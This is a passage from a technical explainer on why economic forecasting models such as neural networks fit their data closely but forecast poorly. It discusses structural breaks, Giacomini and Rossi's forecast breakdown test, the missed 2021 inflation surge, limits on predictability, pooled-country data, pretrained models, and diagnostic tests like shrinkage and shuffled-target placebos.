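In the last row, the relation never changes, but the input starts taking values at which the straight line is badly wrong, so the error jumps as if there had been a break. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows more generally that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. Breaks can also offset each other. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the mean. If the coefficient on an ignored input doubles from 1 to 2 while the input's variance falls from 4 to 1, the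 input contributes 4 to the expected squared error both before (1² × 4) and after (2² × 1). Rossi therefore advises forecasters to track a model's accuracy over time rather than rely on tests of whether its coefficients have changed.

The distinction between the wrong form and a break also depends on the inputs. *Who Saw It Coming?* cites evidence that firms adjust their price plans to consumer price inflation only when inflation is high and the media are paying attention. A network that takes the inflation rate as an input, and whose sample includes some years of high inflation, could learn this as one nonlinear relation. If the sample included only years of low inflation, the same behaviour would look like a break when inflation rose.

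A break is an unlikely explanation for Tang's consumer price results. He split his data at random, so his test months are scattered among his training months, and a lasting change in the Chinese economy would affect both. With only nine test months, though, one or two unusual months could have landed in the test sample by chance. A stable mistake in the network's form is also a poor explanation on its own, because it would have left large training errors, and his were almost zero. But a network with 389 weights could have hidden such a mistake by fitting it together with the noise.

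### The forecast breakdown test

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, turned the comparison of fit and forecast into a formal test. They define a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance significantly worse than in-sample performance. For each forecast they calculate a surprise loss:

surprise loss = loss on the new observation − average loss in the estimation sample

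With squared errors, the loss on the new observation is its squared forecast error, and the average loss is the in-sample mean squared error. If the model keeps working as well as it used to, the surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ

where n is the number of forecasts and σ is an estimate of how much the numerator varies by chance. Above 1.645, the test reports a breakdown at the 5 per cent level. The forecaster may estimate the model once, on a rolling window or on an expanding one, and the formula for σ differs between them.

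Overfitting gives even a sound model a positive average surprise loss in a short sample. To correct for this in a linear regression with a fixed-length estimation window, Giacomini and Rossi subtract 2sk/m from the average surprise loss, where s is the noise variance, k is the number of weights and m is the number of observations in the estimation sample. Akaike's criterion uses the same correction.

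Suppose a forecaster estimates a model with five weights on 100 observations and then makes 100 forecasts without re-estimating it. The in-sample error is 0.95, the out-of-sample error is 1.65, the noise variance is 1 and σ is 3.16. The average surprise loss is 0.70, or 0.60 after the correction of 0.10. The statistic is 10 × 0.60/3.16 = 1.90, which indicates a breakdown. With 20 weights and the same two errors, the correction would be 0.40 and the statistic only 0.95, so overfitting could account for the gap.

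Like Hansen's theorem, the correction is accurate for small regressions but far too small for large ones. With 80 inputs and 100 observations, it is 1.60, while the exact gap is 5.01. A forecaster who applied the test to a large, unpenalised model would therefore tend to find a breakdown even in a stable economy. The raw number of weights would also be the wrong k for a network whose weights have been shrunk.

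The forecast breakdown test checks only whether accuracy has declined, so a model that has always been wrong to the same degree passes. It also allows for inputs whose behaviour changes over time. Giacomini and Rossi simulated a stable relation between inflation and the actual US unemployment rate, whose behaviour shifts over the decades. A standard test for structural breaks wrongly rejected stability in every simulation, while the forecast breakdown test correctly detected no breakdown.

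A positive result can come from either a change in the coefficients or an increase in the noise, and the remedy depends on which it was. If the noise has grown, the best point forecast is unchanged, and the forecaster should only widen the range of uncertainty around it.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation. With the data that forecasters had at the time, they found strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts one year ahead and little evidence at shorter horizons. With revised data, they found some evidence one month ahead and none further out. Because the finding depends on which data they used, it is less secure than either result alone would suggest. When they plotted the surprise losses for one-year forecasts, the breakdowns fell between 1979 and 1987, when Paul Volcker ran the Federal Reserve and fought inflation with very high interest rates.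 They found none under his successor, Alan Greenspan. The volatility of inflation and the way the Federal Reserve set interest rates both helped predict the size of the surprise losses.

### The missed inflation of 2021

US consumer prices rose at an average annualised monthly rate of 6.93 per cent in 2021, which almost nobody expected. The Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89 per cent over its four rounds that year, even though much of the outcome was already known by the later rounds. The Congressional Budget Office's projections averaged 2.65 per cent.

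*Who Saw It Coming?* compares what statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the end of 2020. The table gives each model's average forecast for the year. The typical error is the root mean squared error of a model's twelve monthly forecasts, calculated from the published monthly figures.

| Model | Average forecast for 2021 (per cent) | Typical monthly error (points) |
|---|---|---|
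| ARMA estimated on 1960–2020 | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Autoregression that switches between two regimes | 3.29 | 4.6 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| Average of five machine learning models | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| ARMA estimated on 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| ARMA plus its forecast errors from 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.3 |

Three of the machine learning models were penalised linear regressions, one was a random forest and one was the large neural network described in the first section. Their average did worse than an equation with three parameters, even though it included the nonlinear methods that had helped in earlier periods of stress.

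Stevanović concludes that the cause was the composition of the sample, not the functional form. His best evidence is the ARMA model, which has the same form in the first and fifth rows of the table and differs only in the years used to estimate it. In the long run, its forecasts return to the intercept divided by one minus the coefficient on past inflation. This level is 0.49/0.14, or 3.5 per cent, when the model is estimated on 1960 to 2020, and 0.83/0.10, or 8.3 per cent, when it is estimated on 1973 to 1980. Inflation was low and stable in most decades of the long sample, so the model estimated on it forecast that any rise would fade. This is the third kind of misspecification, in which a model holds a relation constant although it changes.

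Methods designed for changing economies did not help, because the change came after the data ended. A test for breaks can find only those already in the sample. The regime-switching model gave almost no weight to its high-inflation regime, since the latest months looked nothing like it. The model with drifting coefficients learned from the falling prices of 2020 and moved in the wrong direction. From May 2021, as new figures came in, the machine learning models raised their forecasts for the next few months but kept predicting a quick return to normal.

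The 1970s correction worked well for headline inflation, but a forecaster had to decide in advance that the 1970s were the right comparison. Stevanović points out that there were signs at the time, with supply chain pressure four standard deviations above its average, oil prices rising and monetary policy loose. He reports making such a forecast in May 2021. The choice of years still matters, however. Of 56 possible estimation windows, 34 gave an average forecast between 5.5 and 8.5 per cent. The 6.83 per cent forecast is also less impressive than it looks, because its large monthly errors in both directions happened to cancel over the year.

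A more automatic version, which gives more weight to months when oil prices moved as they did in late 2020, forecast 7.82 per cent for headline inflation. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, it forecast 2.21 per cent, barely above the plain ARMA forecast of 2.18 and far below the actual 5.34. With several corrections to choose from, the best one for each index will look good partly by luck. The evidence that the long sample misled the models is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular correction would work next time.

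### Forecasting after a break

Breaks are common in economic data. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, found them in most of the 60 quarterly and monthly series they studied, which ran from 1959 to 2011. Just after a break, a forecaster has almost no data on the new relation. Some models therefore assume the new coefficients resemble the most recent ones, while others assume they resemble the average of all past regimes, so the 2000s could be as close to the 1950s as to the 1990s.

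Bauwens and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. Models that allowed for breaks usually gave more accurate point forecasts, but models without breaks often did better at predicting the whole range of outcomes. A simple rolling window was good enough in many cases.

Whether a rolling window helps depends on the size of the break. Suppose a forecaster predicts a series by its mean, the noise has a variance of 1, and the true mean shifted by δ 20 months ago, after 80 stable months. Using only the last 20 months adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the expected squared forecast error. Using all 100 months adds 1/100 from estimation and (0.8δ)² from the outdated months. The two totals are equal when δ is 0.25. If the shift is smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise, the forecaster does better using all 100 months.

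The forecast error added by using a short window rises steeply with the number of weights. By the formula for linear regression in the previous section, estimating 15 weights adds 0.18 times the noise variance to the forecast error with 100 months of data, and 3.75 times with 20 months. A forecaster with a large model and a short sample may therefore have to keep data from before the economy changed, because dropping them would add more error from overfitting than it would remove from misspecification.

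## Information poverty: inputs that say too little about the future

Even with the right model, a stable economy and a century of monthly data, a forecaster would make errors, because the inputs determine only part of what happens next. Information poverty means they determine so little that no model using them can predict most of the target's variation. Tang attributes his own bad forecasts to this problem.

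### The predictable share

The measure of predictability that Diebold and Kilian applied to US investment compares two forecasts of the same series, one for j periods ahead and one for a much longer horizon of k periods. Each is the best forecast that the available inputs allow:

P = 1 − (expected loss at horizon j) / (expected loss at horizon k)

The loss is usually the squared error. If the series has a fixed mean, the best forecast for the distant future is that mean, and its expected squared error is the variance of the series. The measure then becomes the predictable share:

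predictable share = 1 − (expected squared error of the best forecast) / (variance of the target)

The share of the target's variance that the inputs can explain is the centred R-squared of the best possible forecast. If the share is 0.3, every model that uses only these inputs will leave at least 70 per cent of the variance unexplained, on average over new data.

The predictable share depends on the inputs as well as on the target. Diebold and Kilian point out that asking whether exchange rates are predictable means asking how useful a particular set of information is for forecasting them. Their estimates for investment used only its past values, so a forecaster who also had data on orders might face a higher predictable share. Adding an input can never lower this share, because the best forecast can ignore a useless series. A fitted model can still forecast worse with the extra input, because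 it has to learn from the sample which series to ignore.

P also depends on the choice of k. For a random walk, a series whose changes are pure noise, P equals 1 − j/k. With k set to 40 quarters, P is 97.5 per cent one quarter ahead, even though the next change is entirely unpredictable. For a drifting series, a high P mainly means that the series stays near its last value.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, use a relation that makes the predictable share visible on a chart. They call a forecast rational if its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast itself. The best forecast always has this property, because otherwise the forecaster could improve it by scaling it up or down. For a rational forecast,

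expected squared error = variance of the target − variance of the forecast

The best forecast therefore varies less than the target. If the inputs explain 30% of the target's variance, the forecast's standard deviation is about 0.55 of the target's (the square root of 0.3), so its line on a chart is visibly flatter. Tang's consumer price network followed the actual figures almost exactly in its training months. The best forecast would follow them that closely only if the inputs determined nearly all of next month's inflation.

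### Four shortages

Limited information can mean too few observations, inputs that have little to do with the target, inputs that arrive too late, or shocks that nobody could foresee. Too few observations cause estimation error, which a longer sample would reduce. The other three set a limit on accuracy that more observations of the same inputs cannot raise.

Suppose monthly inflation has a variance of 10, which comes from independent sources. The forecaster's ten inputs account for 3. Another series accounts for 2, but the statistical office publishes it a month too late. Conditions that none of these series measure account for 1, and unforeseeable shocks, such as a war or a failed harvest, account for 4. The table gives the lowest possible squared error and the expected error of a least-squares regression with one weight per input.

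| Inputs | Lowest possible error | Error estimated on 32 months | Error estimated on 320 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten inputs | 7.0 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| Plus the late series, if it came on time | 5.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Plus a series for the unmeasured conditions | 4.0 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Predicting the mean gives an error of 10. With 32 months of data, the regression on the ten inputs has a slightly larger error. Ten times as much data removes nearly all of the estimation error but cannot bring the total below 7. Only better or earlier inputs can reduce it further, to no less than 4.

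The missing series in the last row would be a case of misspecification if someone already published it and the forecaster left it out.

The faster an input changes, the more predictive value it loses when it arrives late. Suppose the latest reading of a survey would predict 30 per cent of the variance of next month's inflation, and each reading equals ρ times the previous one plus noise. A forecaster who has only the previous reading can predict ρ² × 30 per cent, which is 27 per cent for a slow-moving survey with ρ = 0.95 and 7.5 per cent for a volatile one with ρ = 0.5. A one-month delay therefore matters little for a consumer confidence index that drifts slowly, but can make a volatile price series almost useless.

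Tests of forecasting models have to reproduce these delays. In his comparison of forecasts for the US economy, Goulet Coulombe moved 37 slowly published quarterly series, including output, productivity and pay, forward by one quarter, so that each model received only the data a forecaster could have had at the time. Without that step, a test would overstate the predictable share.

### Why weak inputs cannot explain a near-perfect fit

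A predictable share of 30 per cent is not unusually low for macroeconomic data. Goulet Coulombe tested his method on simulated data with signal-to-noise ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2, which he considers typical of macroeconomic forecasting. If these are ratios of variances, the predictable shares are a third, a half and two thirds.

The argument against blaming weak inputs for Tang's consumer price results runs as follows:

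1. The inputs determine 30 per cent of the target's variance, so the best forecast leaves 70 per cent.
2. The other 70 per cent is noise, which no function of the inputs can match except by chance in a particular sample.
3. The estimation sample and the later periods come from the same economy.
4. The best forecast therefore leaves about 70 per cent in the estimation sample as well.
5. A fitted model that leaves almost nothing there must have absorbed the noise of that sample.

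In 32 independent months of normally distributed noise, the best forecast would usually leave between about 50 and 90 per cent of the variance unexplained. The probability that it would leave less than 5 per cent by chance is below one in a trillion.

The third premise is easier to doubt, because inputs can predict a target well in one period and badly in another. For example, a survey of selling prices might have tracked inflation closely until 2018 and poorly afterwards. But such a change is unlikely to be the explanation here, because Tang split the data randomly.

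Weak inputs can therefore explain the consumer price network's poor forecasts, but not its close fit. If Tang is right that the inputs contained little information, his near-zero training errors are evidence of overfitting.

Tang's networks for GDP and M2, by contrast, both fitted and forecast poorly. Weak inputs alone would produce this result, so his explanation is plausible for these two networks, although a network that was too small, or whose weights were shrunk too heavily, to use good inputs would also produce it.

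Weak inputs also cannot make a forecast worse than the mean. If the inputs contain no information about the target, the best forecast is the mean, and its average squared error equals the variance of the target. Any error above that variance has another cause.

Suppose a network's forecasts vary as much as the target does, as its fitted values did, but only 30 per cent of their variance is signal. The target's own noise adds 0.7 times the target's variance to the mean squared error, and the noise in the forecasts adds the same amount, for a total of 1.4 times the variance. Half of this error comes from the limited information in the inputs and half from overfitting. Always predicting the mean would give an error equal to the variance.

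### What Tang's explanation gets right

Weak inputs make overfitting more harmful, because the damage from estimating weights is proportional to the noise. The next table shows the errors of a least-squares regression with 15 weights and 32 observations, as fractions of the target's variance.

| Predictable share | In-sample error | Forecast error | Part due to overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
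| 60% | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 1.74 | 0.84 |

The regression beats the mean only if the inputs determine more than about 48 per cent of the variance.

Tang's remedy of adding more series can also work, because richer inputs give a flexible model more signal to learn. In a regression with T observations and k inputs, one more input improves the expected forecast if it explains more than 1/(T − k − 1) of the variance that the existing inputs leave unexplained. With 32 months and 15 inputs, the new series has to explain more than about 6 per cent of that variance. With 250 months and the same 15 inputs, the threshold is about 0.4 per cent. Shrinkage lowers the threshold, because the penalty limits how much a useless series can worsen the forecast. The larger set of inputs in Tang's exports network may have met this condition.

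Richer inputs can improve a forecast and still leave a large error. In *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) trained a neural network to estimate trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation, from 122 monthly indicators of the US economy. In early 2021 the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected inflation of 2.2 per cent over the following year. The network forecast close to 4 per cent, mainly because of the employment, money and credit indicators, and actual inflation was 7.3 per cent. The indicators therefore contained information about the coming rise that the professional forecasts did not reflect, but the network's forecast was still more than three percentage points too low.

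Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month. Over the whole episode it beat a random walk and a standard trend model, but it was only about as accurate as an autoregression, and professional forecasters anticipated the fall in inflation earlier. He designed the model after the surge, so hindsight may have influenced his choices.

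### The ceiling on US inflation forecasts moved

The predictable share can change even when the forecaster's inputs stay the same. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) compares forecasts for 1970 to 1983 with forecasts for 1984 to 2004. Its main measure is inflation in the GDP price index. Each model used only data for periods up to the date of its forecast, but in the revised form available in 2005. The table gives results for average inflation over the next four quarters.

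| Forecast | Measure | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Typical error, percentage points | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Average of the last four quarters | Squared error relative to the autoregression | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | Squared error relative to the autoregression | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Phillips curve with capacity utilisation | Squared error relative to the autoregression | 0.79 | 1.35 |

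Inflation forecast errors shrank by two thirds, but it became harder to improve on an autoregression, which uses only past inflation. At this horizon, all nine models that added a measure of economic activity beat the autoregression in the earlier period, but none of the ten did in the later period. The standard errors of the relative figures run from 0.05 to 0.20, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss.

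Stock and Watson traced the change to the behaviour of inflation itself. They split quarterly inflation into a trend that drifts and a temporary disturbance that lasts one quarter:

inflation(t) = trend(t) + temporary disturbance(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + trend shock(t)

The standard deviation of shocks to trend inflation fell from 0.91 percentage points before 1984 to 0.26 afterwards, while that of temporary disturbances barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.61. Trend shocks persist, so forecasters can use them once they have happened, but temporary disturbances contain no information about later quarters. A larger share of the movement in inflation after 1984 was therefore useless for forecasting.

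These estimates allow a rough calculation of the predictable share. The same model can be written so that the change in inflation equals a new shock minus θ times the previous one, with θ estimated at 0.275 before 1984 and 0.656 afterwards. The expected squared error j quarters ahead is then the variance of the new shock times 1 + (j − 1)(1 − θ)². With k set to 40 quarters, as Diebold and Kilian did, predictability one quarter ahead falls from 95 per cent before 1984 to 82 per cent afterwards.

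The result is the opposite for the quarterly change in inflation. In this model, past inflation predicts a share θ²/(1 + θ²) of the variance of the next quarterly change. That share rose from 7 per cent before 1984 to 30 per cent afterwards, because a temporary rise in inflation tends to reverse in the following quarter. So even if both made the best possible forecasts, a network that predicts the level of inflation would appear to do worse after 1984, and one that predicts the change would appear to do better. Any claim that a series has become harder to predict therefore needs to state what the forecast errors are compared with.

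The activity measures failed for more than one reason. Stock and Watson note that unemployment, output and similar series also became less volatile after the mid-1980s. An input that varies less explains less of the target even if its coefficient stays the same, which is a loss of information. They also found that the models' coefficients had changed, which is misspecification.

*Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* disputes the premise, arguing that the result depends on the choice of univariate benchmark. The paper found little change in forecast accuracy when the benchmark was a noncausal autoregression, which lets inflation depend on its own future values as well as its past ones.

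### Professional forecasters beyond a few quarters

Professional forecasters have far more inputs than any NARX network, so their record gives some idea of how much information about the future exists. Breitung and Knüppel test how far ahead professional forecasts remain informative, that is, more accurate than the mean of the target. They start with the forecast for the current quarter, whose figure is still unpublished, and move to longer horizons until they can no longer reject the hypothesis that the forecast is uninformative.

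One of their tests compares the mean squared error of the forecasts with the variance of the target. The other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated, and is more reliable in small samples. Neither test requires knowing how the forecasters produced their forecasts, so both can be used on survey forecasts.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *The trouble with predictions*, test forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly covering 1996 to 2016. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which averages the predictions of research institutes and other professionals. By the correlation test, forecasts for the median country were informative up to two quarters ahead for quarterly GDP growth and up to three quarters ahead for year-on-year consumer price inflation.

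The difference between GDP and prices is misleading, because GDP growth is measured quarter on quarter and inflation year on year. The year-on-year rate three quarters from now is roughly the sum of the quarterly rates for the current quarter and the next three. If forecasters can predict that year-on-year rate but not the one for the following quarter, they know something about price rises in the current quarter but nothing about those in the next. On a comparable basis, inflation would be harder to predict than GDP growth. Breitung and Knüppel also cite a 2007 study by Galbraith and Tkacz, in which forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of year-on-year growth were informative for about four.

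Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasts of growth or inflation for the third calendar year ahead cannot be informative, although central banks in the euro area publish projections for that horizon. They defend the projections as scenarios that show how the economy might respond to assumed interest rates. They warn that their tests assume a constant mean. With about 80 quarters of data for each country, the tests could miss a small amount of information at longer horizons. The two tests sometimes disagree, most clearly for Italian GDP, where the estimated limit of informative forecasts is one quarter ahead under one test and five under the other.

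The accuracy of survey forecasts is only a rough guide to how accurate forecasts can be. Diebold and Kilian suggested estimating predictability from surveys but stressed that this assumes the forecasts are optimal. There is reason to doubt that they are. *Bias Tracker* measures systematic errors in the median inflation and GDP growth forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters by comparing them with a machine forecast, rather than with outcomes that became known only later. A Dallas Fed article describes a large literature arguing that Federal Reserve staff forecasts contain information that private forecasts lack. Both findings imply that the consensus forecast does not use all the available information.

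Even the best-informed forecasters can miss a large shock. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compared households, professional forecasters and the policymakers who set US interest rates, and found that all three groups made large errors from 2020 to 2024. In an August retrospective, the Federal Reserve (2025) acknowledged that its staff had significantly underestimated the size and persistence of the inflation surge, and named a lack of similar past episodes as an important difficulty. The staff lacked relevant observations as much as foresight, because they had no examples of an economy reopening after a shutdown from which to estimate the effects.

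### Raising the number of observations by pooling countries

One way to isolate the effect of a small sample is to add observations while keeping the inputs the same. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (Fen and Undavia, 2022) does this for US GDP growth by training models on data from 50 countries together instead of on US data alone. For one method, this raised the number of quarterly observations from 211 to 2,581. The machine learning models used only past GDP growth, consumption growth and unemployment as inputs.

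The test period ran from late 2008 to early 2020. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Model | One quarter ahead, US data | One quarter ahead, pooled data | Five quarters ahead, US data | Five quarters ahead, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with two lags | 2.53 | 2.57 | 3.13 | 2.72 |
| Vector autoregression with four lags | 2.99 | 2.37 | 3.08 | 2.63 |
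| Recurrent neural network | 3.46 | 2.35 | 3.30 | 2.60 |
| Best model from an automated search | 2.41 | 1.97 | 2.92 | 2.61 |

The vector autoregression forecasts several series from the past values of all of them, so it has many more weights than the simple autoregression. The recurrent network has about 17,000 weights. It was the worst model one quarter ahead when trained on US data alone, but training on pooled data cut its squared error by 54 per cent, and it then beat both autoregressions. Since the inputs did not change, more than half of its original error came from the shortage of observations rather than from a limit on what those inputs could predict.

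The simple autoregression, which has few weights to estimate, gained nothing from the extra data at the short horizon. The models with the most weights gained the most, as expected if pooling works mainly by reducing estimation error.

Pooling assumes that countries resemble one another enough to share a model. Fen and Undavia tested this by forecasting US growth with linear models trained on every country except the United States. On average, these models achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement from the full data set. Adding a measure of how rich each country was to the neural network's inputs did not help. But the 2,581 observations contain less information than the same number of independent observations would, because countries often have recessions at the same time.

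The gap between the models and professional forecasters depends on the horizon. One quarter ahead, the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had an error of 1.86, lower than any model's. Five quarters ahead its error was 2.65, and the pooled models' errors were all between 2.60 and 2.72. Because a recurrent network with 17,000 weights, a linear model and a panel of economists were almost equally accurate at that horizon, they are probably close to the limit of what anyone can predict that far ahead. At short horizons the forecasters had later news than the models and also used their own judgment, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The survey's error may also look too large, because Fen and Undavia scored it against data as revised by 2020, and the forecasters could not have known the revisions.

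### Pretrained models

Since 2022, time-series foundation models have taken the idea of borrowing observations much further. They learn from millions of series on many subjects and can then forecast a new series without further training. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three of them, Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai, on New Zealand's GDP. The data are year-on-year growth rates for the whole economy and three broad sectors over 101 quarters, from 1999 to 2024.

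The pretrained models received only past values of the series being forecast. The benchmarks included a forecast that repeats the last value, a standard linear model and two models from New Zealand's central bank that use many indicators. According to Jetwiriyanon and colleagues, the pretrained models matched or beat the benchmarks in both calm and volatile periods. All the models lost accuracy during sudden shocks, but the pretrained models recovered faster than the classical ones.

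If a model without economic indicators can match one with many, either the indicators add little information beyond past growth or the central bank's models could not extract what they add. The result is therefore as consistent with a low limit on how accurately these inputs can predict growth as with a shortage of observations. Measuring growth year on year also favours any method that relies on the recent past.

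In 2026, Goulet Coulombe ran a broader comparison of US forecasts that included TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data. TabPFN learned from artificial data sets, so it cannot have memorised the economic record. The table counts results, measured by root mean squared error, for unemployment, GDP, industrial production, housing starts and inflation at three horizons each.

| Comparison | 2007–2019 | After the pandemic, to early 2025 |
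|---|---|---|
| TabPFN beats the autoregression | 8 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters beats the autoregression | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| TabPFN beats the survey | 9 of 15, with one tie | 8 of 15 |

TabPFN, a model trained on artificial tables, won about as many comparisons as a survey of economists, but the results varied widely between targets. After the pandemic, TabPFN beat the survey at every horizon for GDP and lost at every horizon for industrial production. Its error for industrial production two quarters ahead was 1.85 times the autoregression's, while the survey's was 0.78 times. The post-pandemic samples contain only 13 to 17 quarters, so a few unusual observations can determine which forecast is more accurate in any of these comparisons.

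In 2022, models of industrial production lacked information showing that the usual warning signs of recession were wrong. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates that year, indicators that had fallen before past recessions, such as the production of nondurable materials, fell again, but no recession followed. Among all the forecasts that Goulet Coulombe compared for measures of real activity, only the survey did not predict one. Pretraining can reduce estimation error by teaching a model how series usually behave, but it cannot supply this missing information.

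In forecasts of pre-pandemic GDP one year ahead, the eight methods compared had errors between 0.92 and 1.14 times the autoregression's, with TabPFN and the survey at the lower end. The best method therefore cut the squared error by only about 15 per cent. Such different methods would probably not perform so similarly if the data contained a strong signal that one of them could find.

Language models such as GPT and Claude pose a separate problem for measuring the ceiling on forecast accuracy, because their training text includes news reports, official statistics and economic histories. Suppose a researcher gives a model trained on text up to 2025 the data for 2020 and asks it to forecast inflation in 2021. An accurate answer could come from forecasting or from recall, and telling the model to ignore later events does not remove them from its weights. Because the test period is part of the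 training sample, the measured error is closer to an in-sample error than to a forecast error, and it implies a predictable share that is too high.

Time-series foundation models have the same problem, even if their training collections contain only related series from the same years. If a model were trained on other countries' GDP for 2020, its training data would include information about the pandemic recession it was later tested on forecasting for New Zealand. Testing a model only on outcomes after its training data ends avoids this but again leaves few observations. By December 2026, a model whose training data ended in June 2025 could be tested on only about five quarters of GDP growth.

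## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A forecaster usually can't tell from the fit and forecast errors alone why a model that fits closely forecasts poorly. The next table gives these errors for six linear regressions whose faults are known in advance, calculated with the formulas from the section on overfitting. The target has a variance of 1, and the estimation sample has 100 months. The noise variance is 0.2 with strong inputs and 0.9 with weak ones. In the fifth row, the model lacks the inputs that carry half of the strong signal, so its noise variance is 0.6. In the last row, the mean of the target rises by 1 just after the sample ends.

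| Case | In-sample error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Strong inputs, 5 parameters | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Strong inputs, 80 parameters | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Weak inputs, 5 parameters | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Weak inputs, 80 parameters | 0.18 | 4.69 |
| Half the signal omitted, 5 parameters | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Strong inputs, 5 parameters, mean shifts by 1 | 0.19 | 1.21 |

Three of the six models have an in-sample error of 0.18 or 0.19, but their forecast errors are 0.21, 1.21 and 4.69. Fit alone is therefore almost useless for judging how well a model will forecast.

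The large model with strong inputs and the small model hit by a shift are also easy to confuse, because both fit well and have forecast errors slightly above 1. But the large model needs more shrinkage, while the small one needs a new intercept.

The small model with weak inputs looks like the one that lacks half the signal, because each model's forecast errors are about as large as its errors on the data used to fit it. Only a search for better inputs can show whether the missing signal exists.

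The next table shows how the same six models respond to three experiments: adding the best possible ridge penalty, refitting to a shuffled target, and estimating on 400 months instead of 100. The ridge figures assume the signal is spread evenly over the inputs. In the last row, the extra 300 months all come from before the shift.

| Case | Forecast error, no penalty | Forecast error, best penalty | In-sample error divided by that on a shuffled target | Forecast error with 400 months |
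|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong inputs, 5 parameters | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Strong inputs, 80 parameters | 1.04 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Weak inputs, 5 parameters | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Weak inputs, 80 parameters | 4.69 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| Half the signal omitted, 5 parameters | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Strong inputs, 5 parameters, mean shifts by 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.2 | 1.20 |

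### Simple benchmarks and stronger shrinkage

The easiest test is to forecast the same months with the last observed value and with a linear regression with shrunk coefficients on the network's inputs. If the regression clearly beats the network, the inputs contain usable information. A network can imitate a linear regression, so it should lose by a wide margin only if it fitted noise or if training stopped at poor weights. Retraining it from several starting points shows whether poor weights were the problem.

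If the network forecasts better than the linear model and the last value, the relation is probably nonlinear. If the last value forecasts better than both models, the inputs may add no information beyond the target's own persistence, the sample may be too short even for a shrunk model, or the economy may have changed. If the network only matches the last value, it may have learned nothing from its survey inputs.

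The forecaster can then strengthen the penalty in steps and plot the forecast error at each step, as Chi and colleagues did for US unemployment. A large fall in the error suggests overfitting, and the remaining error helps to identify any other fault. For the two models with 80 parameters, the best penalty cuts the error from 1.04 to 0.45 with strong inputs and from 4.69 to 0.99 with weak ones. Both models overfitted, but only the first had useful inputs. The penalty does not reduce the error of the model that lacks half the signal or the one affected by a shift.

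The forecaster has to choose the penalty on the validation months, not the test months. Even the best penalty leaves some overfitting, and the 0.45 is still more than twice the noise variance, because 100 months are too few to estimate 80 weights well.

Training the same network many times gives a second measure of how much noise it fits. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) refits a model with different random seeds or training splits and breaks down its average out-of-sample R-squared, measured against a forecast of zero:

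R² = 2ag − g² − u

The R-squared is 2ag − g² − u. The alignment, a, is the correlation-like similarity between the average forecast and the outcomes. The aggressiveness, g, is the size of the average forecast relative to the outcomes, and the instability, u, is the spread of the individual forecasts around their average. Suppose a is 0.6, g is 0.9 and u is 0.3. The R-squared is then 1.08 − 0.81 − 0.30, or −0.03. Averaging the forecasts of the refitted networks removes u and raises the R-squared to 0.27. Scaling the average forecast down until g equals a raises it to a², or 0.36, the most that rescaling can achieve.

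High instability (u) is a sign of overfitting, and low alignment (a²) points to weak inputs or the wrong functional form. If a forecaster could refit the two 80-parameter models on many independent samples, u would be 0.84 with strong inputs and 3.79 with weak ones, while a² would be 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. In practice there is only one economic history, and refits with new seeds share most of their data, so they understate the instability.

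### Shuffled targets and random inputs

A placebo test measures how closely the model can fit noise. The forecaster shuffles the target across months, so that the inputs can no longer predict it, and retrains the model.

In linear regression, least squares cancels the same share of the noise whether the target is real or shuffled, so dividing the real in-sample error by the shuffled one estimates the share of the target's variance that is noise. For the large model with weak inputs, the ratio is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9, so its close fit is almost entirely absorbed noise. For the large model with strong inputs, the ratio is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2. The estimate is rough when a model has nearly as many weights as observations. With 80 weights and 100 months, it will typically be off by about a third.

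If a network fits both the real and the shuffled target exactly, both training errors are zero and their ratio is undefined. The training error then doesn't show whether the inputs are related to the real target.

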